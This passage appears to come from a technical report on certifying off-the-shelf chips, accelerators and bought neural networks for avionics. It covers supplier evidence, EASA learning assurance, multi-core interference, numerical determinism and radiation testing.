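In *Assurance Argument Elements for Off-the-Shelf, Complex Computational Hardware*, Ashmore and Sharp (2020), of the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), considered what else an assurance argument would need for a system on a chip, which combines processors, accelerators and other circuits in one device. They argue that a buyer has to assess the chip together with the software of a particular deployment, because assurance for all possible software is practically impossible. Experience of the chip running someone else's software therefore can't count in full.

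They want confidence in four assertions:

- The chip will work in general.
- It will work in unlikely situations.
- The system will detect errors.
- It will protect information.

They then list 28 activities and mark which assertions each one supports, directly or indirectly. The history of previous use indirectly supports only one assertion. Monitoring the manufacturer's errata supports one assertion directly and another indirectly. Documenting and justifying the chip's configuration contributes to all four.

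Most of the 28 activities are tests, analyses or design measures that the buyer carries out. A buyer with few supplier records can still do much of this work, though some of it is harder. For example, many chips contain a "safety island", an isolated part that handles faults elsewhere on the chip. Ashmore and Sharp expect that a buyer will rarely get the island's full design details, but they still want the buyer to look for ways the rest of the chip could interfere with the island, and to cause failures deliberately to see whether the island reacts.

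Chip makers don't intend debug functions for normal operation and may develop them less rigorously. A record that the chip worked well with these functions switched off is therefore no evidence about a product that leaves them on.

Supplier records can't fully rule out hardware Trojans, which are malicious circuits hidden in a chip. Complete control of the supply chain would in theory keep Trojans out, but supply chains are too large and change too often for that. Ashmore and Sharp therefore combine supply-chain monitoring with protections in the surrounding system. The system can respond to a Trojan that stops the chip as it would to any other hardware failure, but if a Trojan corrupts the output, something outside the chip has to catch the error.

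They caution that their list looks more reassuring than it should, since engineers don't yet understand all of these activities well or perform them routinely. The list is most useful to an applicant for finding gaps. An argument based only on service history and errata would fail to address most of the activities on it.

### What an automotive certificate adds

Car makers also buy chips for functions whose failure can kill people, and chip makers have developed some products to ISO 26262, the functional-safety standard for road vehicles. Its automotive safety integrity levels (ASILs) run from A to D. D is the strictest, whereas in aviation A is. *Design Assurance Evaluation of Microcontrollers for safety critical Avionics* (2018) examined whether ISO 26262 prescribes a design process similar to that of DO-254. If it does, avionics companies could reduce their own assurance work.

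ISO 26262 requires chip makers to trace safety requirements but, unlike DO-254, does not require them to trace every requirement down to the detailed design. It mainly addresses random hardware failures, such as a memory cell that flips, while DO-254 concentrates on design errors. An ISO 26262 certificate at ASIL D therefore cannot replace compliance with DO-254 at level A.

The certificate comes with useful documents. A chip maker doesn't know which car its product will end up in, so it assumes a set of safety requirements, designs the chip to meet them, and publishes the assumptions in a safety manual. Three microcontrollers developed for ASIL D have such manuals: NXP's MPC5744P, ST's SPC56ELx and Texas Instruments' TMS570LC4x. In each microcontroller, two processor cores run the same instructions, one slightly behind the other, while hardware compares the results, and error-correcting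 codes protect data on the way to and from memory. The manuals also give the longest time the hardware can take to detect a fault.

The table compares the evidence for these chips with the tasks SWCEH-001 set for avionics companies using complex microcontrollers. It leaves out tasks that a company can do without special help from the chip maker.

| Task in avionics | Help from ISO 26262 evidence |
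|---|---|
| Define and verify how the device is used | Yes: the safety manual covers initial settings, tests and functions to disable |
| Manage known faults | Yes: the maker publishes them in enough detail to judge their effect on safety |
| Keep track of design changes | Yes: the standard requires plans for configuration and change management |
| Integrate the device and understand its failure modes | Yes: the manual describes failure scenarios, and failure rates are central to the standard |
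| Assess quality management and production | No direct help |
| Document service experience | No direct help: the maker need not record how cars have used the chip |

The last row is surprising because a popular automotive chip must accumulate a very large number of operating hours. An avionics company may claim those hours, but it has to find the records itself.

An applicant should first check which parts of the network's hardware the certificate covers. On a large automotive chip, it might cover a pair of ordinary cores but not the accelerator. Two identical cores also share any design error, so comparing their results won't reveal it.

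The maker's assumptions may not suit an aircraft either. A component often responds to a detected fault by entering a safe state, for instance by shutting down an output. A car can then slow down and stop. In an aircraft, losing the runway detector's output is harmless if the detector only draws an outline on a display, but dangerous if an automatic landing system depends on it in fog. The applicant therefore has to compare each assumption in the safety manual with its own safety assessment.

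### A vendor's evidence package

Some vendors also sell evidence meant for aviation. Aubrey, Davenport and Fogli, in *Using Intel® Airworthiness Evidence Package (Intel®AEP) to Meet COTS Objectives*, describe Intel's product, which gives licensed customers confidential data about certain processors. Intel took evidence it had created for ISO 26262 and for IEC 61508, the corresponding industrial standard, and mapped it to DO-254. It then added material such as reports on field failures and their causes. Intel says the package can help with approval at levels A to D.

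The package and Intel's public documents correspond to at least six of the eight COTS objectives:

| Objective | What Intel says it provides | What the applicant still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| COTS-1: complexity | A list of the chip's components, adapted to the customer's use | Classify the device |
| COTS-2: component management | An account of the development process; notices of changes and discontinued products | Run its own process for selecting and tracking parts |
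| COTS-4: microcode | Information on the quality process for microcode and firmware | Check that this covers the installed version |
| COTS-5: known faults | Errata sheets, open to all customers, and field failure reports | Assess each fault for its own use |
| COTS-6: failure modes and common modes | Calculated failure rates and an analysis of single causes that defeat several protections | Pass the results to the system safety assessment |
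| COTS-7: intended function and interfaces | An inventory of unused functions and an analysis of how parts of the chip could interfere | Test the chip with its own software and board |

The package also includes an analysis of radiation effects, which the eight objectives don't cover but EASA usually asks for separately. At the start of each licence, Intel's safety engineers meet the customer's team to learn which functions the system will use. They then compare that use with the general cases they based their analyses on and examine the differences.

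This is a sales document that only lists the contents of the evidence, so an authority would have to check whether the analyses are sound. Still, it shows that a large chip maker is willing to release, at least under licence, the kind of data that Daedalean could not get for GPUs.

An applicant can use the same list when approaching an accelerator vendor. It would need to add the vendor's libraries, since the package Aubrey and colleagues describe covers silicon, microcode and firmware. An applicant with a very small network, like the one in GE's runway-alignment example, could avoid that request by running its own code on an ordinary processor that comes with such a package.

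### Learning assurance and the W-shaped process

Hardware records would not show that a network's training data included no snow. To address such problems, EASA has developed *learning assurance*, which extends development assurance to functions learned from data. It consists of planned, systematic work to show that engineers have found and corrected the errors in the learning process. The resulting network must meet its requirements, handle inputs that were not in its training data and tolerate small disturbances. EASA regards its first joint report with Daedalean as a major step in defining the idea.

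Engineers usually draw conventional development as a V. They work down the left side from requirements to detailed design, and up the right side through tests at each level. EASA's process has a second V for learning, which makes a W:

1. Engineers give the network its requirements and describe the conditions in which it has to work.
2. They collect, label and divide the data.
3. They choose a type of network and train it.
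4. They verify the trained network on data that played no part in training. This completes the first V.
5. They convert the network into the form that will run in the aircraft, and install it on the target hardware.
6. They verify this converted version, called the inference model.
7. They check the data and the learning process once more, and test whether the complete function meets the requirements from step 1.

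These steps apply to the *machine-learning constituent*, which is the network and its input and output processing. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer explain in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* why the middle of the W is so important. The existing software and hardware standards take over at step 5, but engineers can't establish that the installed network still behaves like the trained one by checking each item separately. They have to check this after integration.

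The process leaves a trail of records:

| Record | What it has to establish | Example for the runway detector |
|---|---|---|
| Operating conditions | The limits within which the network must work | Distances, approach angles, light, weather and types of runway |
| Data requirements | How complete, accurate and well labelled the data must be | A minimum share of snow-covered runways; corner positions correct to two pixels |
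| Provenance and labelling | Where each item came from and what people did to it | The flight and camera, who marked the corners and who checked them |
| Training choices | How developers produced this version | Starting weights, settings, library versions and computer |
| Independent test data | Performance on data separate from training | Images from airports that are absent from the training set |
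| Conversion | That the installed network performs as well as the trained one | Outputs before and after conversion to 8-bit numbers |
| Configuration | Which data and training run produced the delivered file | A version number that links the file to its dataset |

These records are also useful after approval. If pilots report that the detector misses runways with fresh black tar, engineers can check whether the training data included such runways and whether people labelled them correctly. Without the records, they could confirm the problem by testing but might never find its cause.

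EASA treats the training computer and its software less strictly than the data. Developers must identify both, but need to qualify them only if they claim that the training process itself reliably produces a safe network. The preferred approach is to rely as little as possible on the training tools and concentrate on the frozen network. This suits a buyer because they may never learn what computer the seller used.

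The hardware records matter again when an applicant changes the platform on which the network runs. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the earlier approval doesn't carry over automatically, so the applicant has to analyse the effects of the change and decide which objectives to reassess. A new accelerator driver could therefore require the applicant to revisit part of the work on the network, and an applicant that isn't told about driver changes can't know when to do so.

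### A first agreement with the FAA

The FAA has no equivalent of the W-shaped process and prefers to learn from individual projects. Its first example is a function by Collins Aerospace that recommends a cruising altitude to the pilots. The function uses a small neural network in place of an algorithm that needs much more computation. It is at level D because the pilots can ignore the advice.

Collins gave the FAA an overview of the network and its operating conditions, a description of the training data and process, and test results. Collins and the FAA then agreed on how this evidence could satisfy the airworthiness requirements. They recorded the agreement in an approved issue paper, the document the FAA uses to settle new certification questions on a project. Bezzecchi and colleagues call the project a pathfinder, though Cofer works for Collins.

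Collins's network is an easy case compared with one that processes camera images. The older algorithm can presumably calculate the right altitude for any input, so Collins would not have needed people to label its data. Collins also had its own training records. An applicant who bought a network could supply the test results and operating conditions, but would have to ask the seller for most of the other records.

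### What the new guidance offers a buyer

EASA sets out its detailed expectations in a series of non-binding concept papers. Issue 2 appeared in March 2024. In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) dates the proposed third issue to 3 June 2026. EASA opened it to comments for ten weeks and describes it as the last concept paper planned under its current AI roadmap. The third issue also covers reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error, and systems that act with little or no human involvement.

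EASA is also developing binding rules. On 10 November 2025, it published Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07, which sets out detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation in response to the European Union's AI Act. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence AI Consultation* (2025) describes the notice as the first of two stages. In September 2026, EASA was still presenting it to other authorities as a proposal.

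The corresponding industry standard is late. A joint committee of SAE International and EUROCAE, the European standards body for aviation equipment, is writing it as ARP6983 and ED-324. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation to the FAA, gave June 2026 as the target for publication. The first SAE ballot had produced about 1,800 comments, and a second was to follow in March 2026. In October 2026, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, the web page for its half of the committee, still listed ED-324 as a draft, with a new target of 31 December 2026. Supporting information and worked use cases are due in June 2027.

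The first edition will cover only networks up to level C that learn from labelled data before installation and then stay fixed. EASA also intends, at first, not to accept machine learning in items at level A or B. Both limits therefore exclude GE's level A runway-alignment system and a runway detector that steers an aircraft in fog.

The draft standard offers little help with certifying the accelerator. According to the committee's presentation, it treats supporting hardware such as graphics processors as "random hardware". This seems to mean that it covers their random failures and leaves design errors to the existing hardware standards, so the applicant would still have to meet the eight COTS objectives.

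The committee's presentation includes no separate procedure for pre-trained or bought networks, and EASA's summary of its rule proposal doesn't mention them. If the ordinary objectives apply, the applicant must produce the records in the table above or get them from the seller.

*When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post about the opening chapters of the proposed third issue, reports that EASA may cautiously allow off-the-shelf models, including large language models, with strict limits on how critical the function may be and careful evaluation of performance. If this is accurate, a buyer could make up for missing training records with tests, but only for less critical functions. That would resemble GE's earlier argument for its level D battery monitor, which left out the two premises about how developers had made the network.

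The same blog post reports that EASA would let systems gather service experience in "shadow operations". The runway detector could run on ordinary flights, with the real hardware and library, without anyone using its output. Engineers would compare its positions with the aircraft's known track. This would solve the reporting problem, because the engineers would look for every error instead of waiting for complaints. The experience would still cover only the airports and weather that those flights encountered.

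The FAA's thinking could also help buyers. It worries that ED-324 concentrates too much on the development process and too little on the finished network. In meetings with industry it has described six characteristics that applicants should turn into requirements and support with evidence:

- precision, or how closely outputs agree with those in the development data
- behaviour inside and outside the intended operating conditions
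- expected error in use
- statistical confidence in the output
- sensitivity to small changes in the input
- completeness of the development data

A buyer could estimate expected error, confidence and sensitivity with its own images, without the seller's help. But precision and completeness, at least as the FAA defines them, depend on the development data. An approach based on the finished network would therefore reduce but not eliminate a buyer's dependence on the seller's records.

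Developers often start with a network that someone else trained on millions of everyday photographs, then train it further on their own runway images. An applicant that does this has complete records for the second stage and perhaps none for the first. The second stage may not remove everything the network learned in the first, including a hidden reaction to some unusual pattern. Until the guidance is clearer, an applicant should either assume that an authority will ask about both stages or, if it has enough images, train from random starting weights.

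### Obtaining the missing records

The three purchasing cases differ in who holds each record and whether the applicant can create a substitute.

| Record | Bought processor | Bought network | Sealed product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip manual, errata and change notices | From the chip maker, sometimes only under licence | The same, if the applicant chooses the chip | Only if the product maker has them and passes them on |
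| Chip failure modes and rates | From a vendor's safety package, if there is one | The same | At most for the whole product |
| Service history | Of the chip in other uses | Of the chip, and perhaps of the network in other products | Of the complete product |
| Operating conditions | The applicant writes them | The applicant writes those for the aircraft; the seller knows those for training | Datasheet limits; the applicant writes those for the aircraft |
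| Data provenance and labelling | The applicant's own | The seller's, often withheld | The maker's, if it kept any |
| Training choices | The applicant's own | The seller's, sometimes published | The maker's, usually secret |
| Independent test data | The applicant creates them | The applicant creates them | The applicant creates them |
| Conversion checks | The applicant performs them | The applicant performs them, if it installs the network | The maker's; the applicant can test only the finished product |

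A smart camera sold as a sealed product and used for five years in car parks has run the same chip, library and network together, so its service history is better evidence about its hardware than a graphics card's would be. This is true only if the maker didn't change the software during that time. The camera's history also doesn't cover use around runways.

Contract terms can improve the applicant's position in several ways:

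- The supplier announces every change to the silicon, microcode, library or weights, and delivers no new version without the applicant's consent.
- The supplier shares its fault list under a confidentiality agreement and keeps reporting new faults for as long as the aircraft fly.
- A camera maker obtains the same commitments from its own suppliers, so that a fault in the chip doesn't stay with the chip maker.
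- An independent examiner inspects the training data at the seller's premises and reports to the applicant and the authority.

The last arrangement is for sellers who can't share their images, for example because they licensed them from others. It also fits EASA's advice that authorities consider which documents and audit access they need and which material they could leave to independent assessors.

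A stronger version is escrow, in which the seller deposits the data, labels, training programs and design documents with a neutral third party, which releases them if an agreed event occurs, such as the seller's bankruptcy. This protects the applicant after approval, when it may have to retrain the network because of a newly discovered weakness. The deposit doesn't help with the first approval if it cannot be inspected until its release, so the contract should also let an examiner inspect it before approval.

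The examiner could test whether the deposit is complete by retraining the network from it. The new weights may differ slightly from the delivered ones even if nothing is missing. As Ashmore and Sharp point out, the order in which a parallel processor adds numbers can change the result. Such differences can grow over a long training run, so the examiner would have to compare the two networks' performance on the same images rather than their files.

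A contract can't recover records that the seller never made. If a company collected its pictures from the internet and didn't note who labelled them, neither an audit nor escrow will produce the names. Bargaining power also limits what an applicant can obtain. Daedalean found that aviation buys too few chips to influence the large vendors, so an applicant will probably have more success with a small company that sells networks for aircraft. The applicant should settle the terms before choosing the product.

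## Measurements on the hardware

When a supplier keeps its design records secret, the applicant can still measure the device as it runs. For a chip that runs a neural network, the most useful things to measure are how long it takes to produce an output, whether it gives exactly the same output for the same input, and how often radiation corrupts its outputs.

### Why other programs slow the network down

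The claim that the runway detector delivers each position within 50 milliseconds relied on the network taking at most 40 milliseconds on its accelerator. The network's running time depends on what else the chip is doing. On many chips the accelerator shares the main memory with the processor cores, and when several of them request data at once, some have to wait, which engineers call interference.

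*Ripple* (2026) measures how a GPU's use of shared memory slows a program running on the processor cores of the same chip. The program read about 150 gigabytes per second while the GPU worked on data that fitted in its own 24-megabyte cache, but only about 85 when the GPU's data no longer fitted and had to come from the shared memory. A calculation that used no memory kept its full speed, so the shared memory must have caused the slowdown.

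Accelerators also slow each other down. According to *H-EYE* (2024), two networks running at the same time on NVIDIA's Orin AGX, one on the GPU and one on a separate deep-learning accelerator, ran at 68% of their normal speed. At that speed, an image that normally takes the runway detector 30 milliseconds would take 44, which is over its limit.

### What AMC 20-193 requires

AMC 20-193, the European guidance on multi-core processors, deals with this problem, and the FAA's *Use of Multi-Core Processors* (2024) is its American counterpart. EASA uses the term "interference channel" for any property of the platform through which programs could disturb each other, such as shared memory, shared caches and the connections between cores. AMC 20-193 covers processors with at least two active cores if the hardware or any of its software is at level A, B or C.

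| What the applicant has to do, apart from planning and reporting | Levels A and B | Level C |
|---|---|---|
| Determine and document the processor's settings | Yes | Yes |
| Identify the interference channels and verify the protection against them | Yes | Optional, unless the safety analysis requires strict separation of programs |
| Verify that demand for shared resources never exceeds what is available | Yes | No |
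| Verify that all software works and finishes on time with everything running | Yes | Yes |
| Test the exchange of data and control between programs | Yes | Yes |
| Detect and contain failures inside the processor | Yes | No |

The applicant also needs each program's worst-case execution time, which is the longest the program can take to run. The applicant may time a program alone if other programs have been shown not to delay it. Otherwise the applicant has to determine the time by analysis and confirm it by testing on the real chip, with all the software running in its final configuration. EASA considers simulation less likely to find errors, because the delays arise in proprietary mechanisms that a simulation may not reproduce.

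It is unclear whether this guidance covers GPUs. EASA exempts cores whose only link is a conventional avionics data bus, and gives graphics processors controlled by another core as an example. But it does not exempt cores that share memory, a cache or an internal interconnect, so on the most natural reading the guidance covers a GPU that shares its chip's main memory. The guidance also assumes that programs stay on the cores assigned to them at start-up, whereas a GPU distributes work over its cores as it runs, so the applicant would have to justify that behaviour separately.

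### The ONERA and Airbus analysis

Researchers at Airbus and the French aerospace laboratory ONERA examined how AMC 20-193 and AMC 20-152A, the source of the eight COTS objectives, apply to chips with accelerators. Lesage, Boniol and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the Certification of Hybrid Architectures*, use a method called PHYLOG, which breaks each objective of AMC 20-193 down into claims and evidence. They describe the chip in PHYLOG's modelling language, PML, in which every component has a role:

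- An initiator, such as a processor core, starts requests.
- A target, such as the main memory, answers them.
- A transporter, such as a bus, carries them.

A transaction is the path of one request. Engineers can search the model for transactions that might delay each other. If a core fetches a camera image while the GPU fetches weights, both transactions pass through the same memory controller, so the engineers have found an interference channel.

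The activities that Lesage and colleagues derive from AMC 20-152A mostly follow the COTS objectives, but they also want the applicant to study complex cores with stress programs as well as documents. For AMC 20-193, they sort accelerators by how they reach the rest of the chip:

| Category | Example | Role in the model |
|---|---|---|
| Tightly coupled: works as part of a core | Vector unit of an Arm core | None of its own; the core remains the initiator |
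| Passive: never starts a request to a shared resource | NVIDIA's open NVDLA design with its memory kept to itself | Target |
| Semi-active: fetches its own data when a core tells it to | NVDLA connected to the main memory; neural processing unit of NXP's i.MX 8M Plus | Initiator |
| Active: works independently and sends many requests | GPU of NVIDIA's Jetson AGX Xavier | One or more initiators |

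The GPU is the hardest component to model because its scheduling policy can only be guessed at. Lesage and colleagues treat all 512 of its cores as a single initiator, which covers any way the scheduler might assign the work. This is sound only if the platform lets just one application use the GPU at a time. Several applications could share it safely if each had its own group of cores, but that would rely on an undocumented feature, which conflicts with keeping within the manufacturer's specification.

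NXP's manual describes the neural processing unit of the i.MX 8M Plus only in outline. The software that sends a network to this unit may also move operations the unit doesn't support to the ordinary cores. The applicant may therefore not know which software runs where, although AMC 20-193 requires the applicant to know this. The NVDLA was easier to model because NVIDIA published its design.

The analysis identifies where interference could occur but does not measure it. When a chip has little documentation, the analysis can cover only the internal paths that the engineers know about.

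### Measured delays on an embedded GPU

Lesage, Boniol and Pagetti, three of the ONERA researchers, measured interference on the same Xavier chip in *COOK Access Control on an embedded Volta GPU* (2024). They ran an industrial network for drone detection and avoidance, first alone and then beside a second copy. The rate for one copy fell from 113 to 49 inferences per second, slightly less than half, so sharing the GPU added overhead. Fewer than 0.5% of the GPU operations took more than ten times as long as the fastest run of the same operation, but the slowest took 1,200 times as long.

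The researchers then intercepted the programs' calls to the GPU and added a lock, so that only one program could use it at a time. They tried three versions:

| Version | Inferences per second, alone | Inferences per second, beside a second copy |
|---|---|---|
| No lock | 113 | 49 |
| The GPU's own queue requests and releases the lock | 37 | 32 |
| The program waits for each operation to finish | 67 | 25 |
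| A separate helper thread waits instead | 84 | 26 |

The second and third versions kept the two programs' operations apart. The worst slowdown fell to about 200 times with the second version, close to the worst case for a network running alone, but was still about 800 times with the third. Lesage, Boniol and Pagetti suspect that the slowdowns come from shared software queues, caches that the other program has filled, and slow switches between programs. They could not separate these causes because the platform is closed. They also let the chip vary its clock speed, which may explain some of the spread.

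Measurements can also correct a model. In *Interferences within a certifiable design methodology for high-performance multi-core platforms*, Khelassi, Suchert and colleagues (2026) describe small test programs that each exercise one path through the chip. Engineers run these programs in combination, and if two paths that should be independent slow each other down, the model needs revising. In their analysis of a Raspberry Pi 4, Khelassi and colleagues identified an interference channel that is easy to overlook. One core can disturb another core's private cache, because an entry that drops out of the shared cache is also removed from the private one. However, they had so little documentation for the board's GPU that they modelled it as a single block.

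### Why the longest observed time is not the worst case

Suppose the applicant times a million images on the runway detector's accelerator and the slowest takes 38 milliseconds. By the statistics used for service history, the probability that an image takes longer than this could still be as high as three in a million, with 95% confidence. At 20 images per second, the detector processes 72,000 images an hour, so the test is compatible with

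72,000 × 3 / 1,000,000 ≈ 0.2

slower images per hour. To support a rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour, the applicant would have to time about 22 billion images without a slower one, which would take one chip 300,000 hours. One late image may be harmless if the next arrives 50 milliseconds later. The applicant could therefore set the requirement for several late images in a row, but would then have to show that delays don't come in bursts.

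The calculation also assumes that the tests are a fair sample of conditions in flight. The longest delay may occur only when the GPU switches programs while the camera, the network and a maintenance program are all accessing the memory. This may never happen on the test bench, however many images the applicant times. Stress programs that flood the memory make this more likely during tests, but engineers can target only the resources they know about.

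To prove a worst-case time, engineers need a model that covers every state of the chip that affects timing and how the chip chooses between competing requests. Lesage and colleagues knew of very few such models for GPUs. Even an accelerator's demand for memory may be hidden. *Shared Memory-contention-aware Concurrent DNN Execution for Diversely Heterogeneous System-on-Chips* (2023) had to estimate it for a closed accelerator from the traffic that the same network layer caused on the GPU.

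Measurements can therefore support the claim that no image took longer than 38 milliseconds in a million trials on specified chips, with a given driver, clock setting and set of programs. Without the vendor's help, they can't rule out that an untested combination is slower. If the vendor disclosed how the memory controller orders requests, engineers could at least calculate the longest wait for memory.

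### Why the same weights can give different outputs

A frozen network is deterministic as mathematics, but a chip rounds its results, and the rounding depends on the order of the calculation. Suppose a chip keeps only three significant digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4:

(100 + 0.4) + 0.4 → 100 + 0.4 → 100

100 + (0.4 + 0.4) → 100 + 0.8 → 101

In the first order, rounding removes each small number, but in the second, the two small numbers together are large enough to change the sum. A detector that reports a runway when the sum exceeds 100.5 would therefore report one only in the second case.

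A network layer adds up hundreds or thousands of products, and the chip divides them into groups to add them in parallel. With ordinary 32-bit numbers, which carry about seven digits, the differences are tiny. But developers often use 16-bit numbers to save time and memory, and these carry about three digits, as in the example.

*Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) explains what determines the order of additions on a GPU. The library chooses a routine, called a kernel, based on the size of the data, the number format and the library's version, so an update can change the order even if the weights stay the same. Different generations of GPU also group the additions differently. In some kernels, each parallel thread adds its result to a shared total when it finishes, so the order can change between runs on the same chip.

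Results can also depend on who made the chip. *Mind the Gap* (2025) compares AI accelerators and includes an operation that places values at listed positions. When the same position was listed more than once, 10,000 runs on NVIDIA hardware gave identical results, but 10,000 runs on AMD hardware gave three different results. An applicant who had tested only on the NVIDIA hardware would have had no reason to suspect a problem.

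### Measured differences between builds

Cruz Romero and Maldonado Guerra (2026), in *INT8 Quantization Makes ARM Edge Inference Dispatch-Invariant*, measured the effect with a small image classifier on four Raspberry Pi boards. They kept the weights and the 1,000 test images the same and changed either the board or the set of kernels. They also compared 32-bit numbers with 8-bit integers.

| What they changed | Images with a different output, 32-bit numbers | Images with a different output, 8-bit integers |
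|---|---|---|
| The board, with the standard kernels | 0 of 1,000 | 0 of 1,000 |
| The kernels, on the same board | 1,000 of 1,000 | 0 of 1,000 |

With 32-bit numbers, changing the kernels altered every output. On average, the two versions agreed in the first 15 of the 23 binary digits compared, but in the worst case they agreed in only the first 3. None of the 1,000 images received a different label, because a classifier only picks the highest of several scores. The runway detector is more vulnerable to these changes because it sends coordinates to the guidance equipment, and every shift in its output is passed on.

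The 8-bit version is exact because adding integers requires no rounding. Cruz Romero and Maldonado Guerra confirmed this for two larger networks, which gave identical outputs for 500 images each on two different processors. An exception is an instruction on some x86 processors that adds pairs of products and caps each sum at 32,767. Two products of 255 × 127 add up to 64,770, so this instruction would lose almost half of the total, and a kernel that avoids it would get a different result.

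In the same study, the researchers once requested a particular set of kernels. The software accepted the request but ran the standard kernels without reporting an error, so the researchers had compared the standard kernels with themselves and had to discard the result. An applicant should therefore record which kernels actually ran.

Common tools can make it difficult to trace the code installed on a chip back to the layers of the network. Perotto, Fernandes Pires and colleagues point out in *Thinking the Certification Process of Embedded ML-Based Aeronautical Components Using AIDGE* that widely used AI platforms may be open source, but the modules that install a network on the target chip are proprietary or opaque. They are developing an open alternative that makes this tracing possible.

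Where exact agreement is impossible, an applicant can check whether the differences change any decisions. Suppose the runway scores from two builds never differ by more than 0.002 in tests. If that limit holds, both builds make the same decision on any image whose score is further than 0.002 from the threshold, so engineers only have to examine the images closer to it. *Reliability Testing of Medical Model Performance under Distributed Deployment* (2026) applies the same reasoning to medical images. However, 0.002 is again only an observed maximum, and an untested image might produce a larger difference.

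These tests support the claim that the outputs of the build in the aircraft match those of the build that passed the accuracy tests, exactly or within a stated tolerance. They do not show that the outputs are right, because both builds can give the same wrong output. Without the vendor's documentation, the applicant can't predict which kernels the next driver will use, and so has to repeat the comparison for every new version.

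### What a flipped bit does

A neutron from cosmic radiation can flip a bit in a chip without damaging the chip. The effect depends on which bit flips. If a weight of 0.5 is stored as a 32-bit floating-point number, flipping its last bit changes it to about 0.50000006, but flipping the highest bit of the exponent changes it to about 1.7 × 10³⁸. Storing weights as 8-bit integers limits the error. A weight of 5 might become 4 or 69, but it always stays between −128 and 127.

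Many flips have no effect on the output. The chip may overwrite the value before using it, or multiply it by a pixel that is zero. If a layer's result is negative both with and without the flip, the next function may replace it with zero in either case. Error-correcting memory repairs many flips before the chip uses the value. A flip in an intermediate result disappears with the next image, but a flipped weight affects every image until the software reloads it.

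Engineers distinguish crashes, which the system can detect, from silent data corruption, in which the chip delivers a wrong output without warning. In tests of image classifiers, they call a silent error critical if it changes the label and tolerable if it doesn't. Critical errors are the ones that could become undetected misleading errors if no monitor elsewhere in the system catches them.

### Injecting faults

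In a fault-injection test, engineers change a value deliberately, run the network and compare the output with the correct one. There are far too many possible flips to try them all, so they take a random sample. To estimate the share of flips that change a decision to within a margin *e*, they need about

*n* = *z*² × *p*(1 − *p*) / *e*²

injections, where *p* is the true share and *z* is 2.58 for 99% confidence. With a margin of one percentage point and the least favourable *p* of 50%, this gives about 16,600 injections, however large the network is. If only about 1% of flips change a decision, a margin of one point is useless. Narrowing it to a tenth of a point takes about 66,000.

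This precision applies only to the faults the engineers chose to inject. The simplest method, flipping single bits in the running software, requires no knowledge of the chip. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026) instead simulated faults in the logic gates of a production-class GPU, using more than three million hours of simulator time. When these faults corrupted a result, they flipped a single bit less often than they corrupted it in other ways, which included flipping several bits, replacing values with zero, and producing results that were infinite or not a number. An applicant who injects only single flips could therefore get a precise measurement that doesn't represent the effects of real hardware faults.

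*Probing Weaknesses in GPU Reliability Assessment* (Yang, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2024) likewise warns that software methods often ignore the hardware's complexity and can lead to poor decisions about protection. *ENFOR-SA* (Tonetto, Traiola and colleagues, 2026) states that accurate analysis needs a model that matches the chip's design register by register. Only the vendor is likely to have such a model for a commercial accelerator.

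### Testing in a particle beam

A beam test avoids this problem because the particles hit the real chip. Engineers place the device in a beam of neutrons or protons, run the network continuously and count the wrong outputs. They divide the number of errors by the number of particles per square centimetre to get the cross-section, σ. The error rate in flight is then

rate = σ × flux,

where the flux is the number of particles per square centimetre per hour in flight.

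AMD's deep learning processing unit, a commercial accelerator design, was tested in May 2021 at ChipIr, a British neutron source. It ran ResNet-50, a common image classifier, with 8-bit numbers for about three hours. *Evaluation of Xilinx Deep Learning Processing Unit under Neutron Irradiation* (2022) reports that the image got the wrong label in 0.78% of the runs. These 46 critical errors gave a cross-section of 8.3 × 10⁻¹⁰ square centimetres, with a 95% confidence interval from 6.1 to 11.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. According to *Single Event Effects Assessment of UltraScale+ MPSoC Systems under Atmospheric Radiation* (2023), they were only 1.57% of all silent errors.

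The figure of 0.78% is not an error rate for an aircraft, because the beam is vastly more intense than natural radiation. For an airliner at about 12 kilometres, engineers often assume 6,000 neutrons per square centimetre per hour. The cross-section then gives

8.3 × 10⁻¹⁰ × 6,000 ≈ 5 × 10⁻⁶

critical errors per hour of continuous operation. That is within the allowance for a major failure condition but 50 times too high for a hazardous one.

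The error rate could be much higher for a runway detector. The test counted an error as tolerable if the label stayed the same, but a runway detector outputs coordinates, and some of the 98% of silent errors that left the label unchanged might shift those coordinates. If they all did, the rate would be about 3 × 10⁻⁴ per hour. The applicant therefore has to run its own network in the beam and decide beforehand how large a shift in position counts as an error. There are fewer neutrons at the low altitudes where the detector is used, but a weight corrupted during the cruise may still be wrong at landing.

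Beam tests also work on accelerators whose design is secret. In *Vision Transformer Reliability Evaluation on the Coral Edge TPU*, Coelho, Bodmann and colleagues (2025) exposed Google's small Coral accelerator to neutrons while it ran vision transformers, a newer type of image network. ISIS, the beam facility, equates the exposure to more than 258 billion years of natural radiation in New York (*Testing the robustness of new AI technology for image processing*). This is hard to believe, because the exposure would have taken well over a century at the intensity of the AMD test. The same figure in hours instead of years would be plausible.

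Researchers can combine beam tests with software fault injection. *Cross-Layer Reliability Evaluation and Efficient Hardening of Large Vision Transformers Models* covers 12 vision transformers on two NVIDIA GPU architectures, with more than 70 hours in a neutron beam and more than 600 hours of software fault simulation. The study first identified the errors that faults cause in the networks' basic operations. For an applicant without the chip's design, errors observed in a beam are a better basis for software injection than a guess that each fault flips a single bit.

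Beam tests can also reveal behaviour that injection missed. In *Shooting Neutrons at Neurons* (2026), a network that recognises handwritten digits kept its accuracy of about 82% in runs of about 20 minutes, but in two of six runs of about four hours, its accuracy suddenly collapsed. The cause may lie outside the stored weights, the only part the researchers' fault-injection simulations covered. The network also kept learning during the long runs, so a detector with fixed weights might behave differently, but a short test would have missed the collapse whether or not learning contributed to it.

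Beam test results apply to a narrow configuration. *Proton Irradiation Characterization of an Open-Source ML Accelerator on a Zynq UltraScale+* (2026) limits its cross-sections to one board running one network on ten fixed images. The researchers could not trace the wrong outputs to a specific component. The edge of their narrow beam may have reached the neighbouring memory chip, and they always ran the wide beam after the narrow one, so accumulated exposure could explain some of the difference between the two beams' results.

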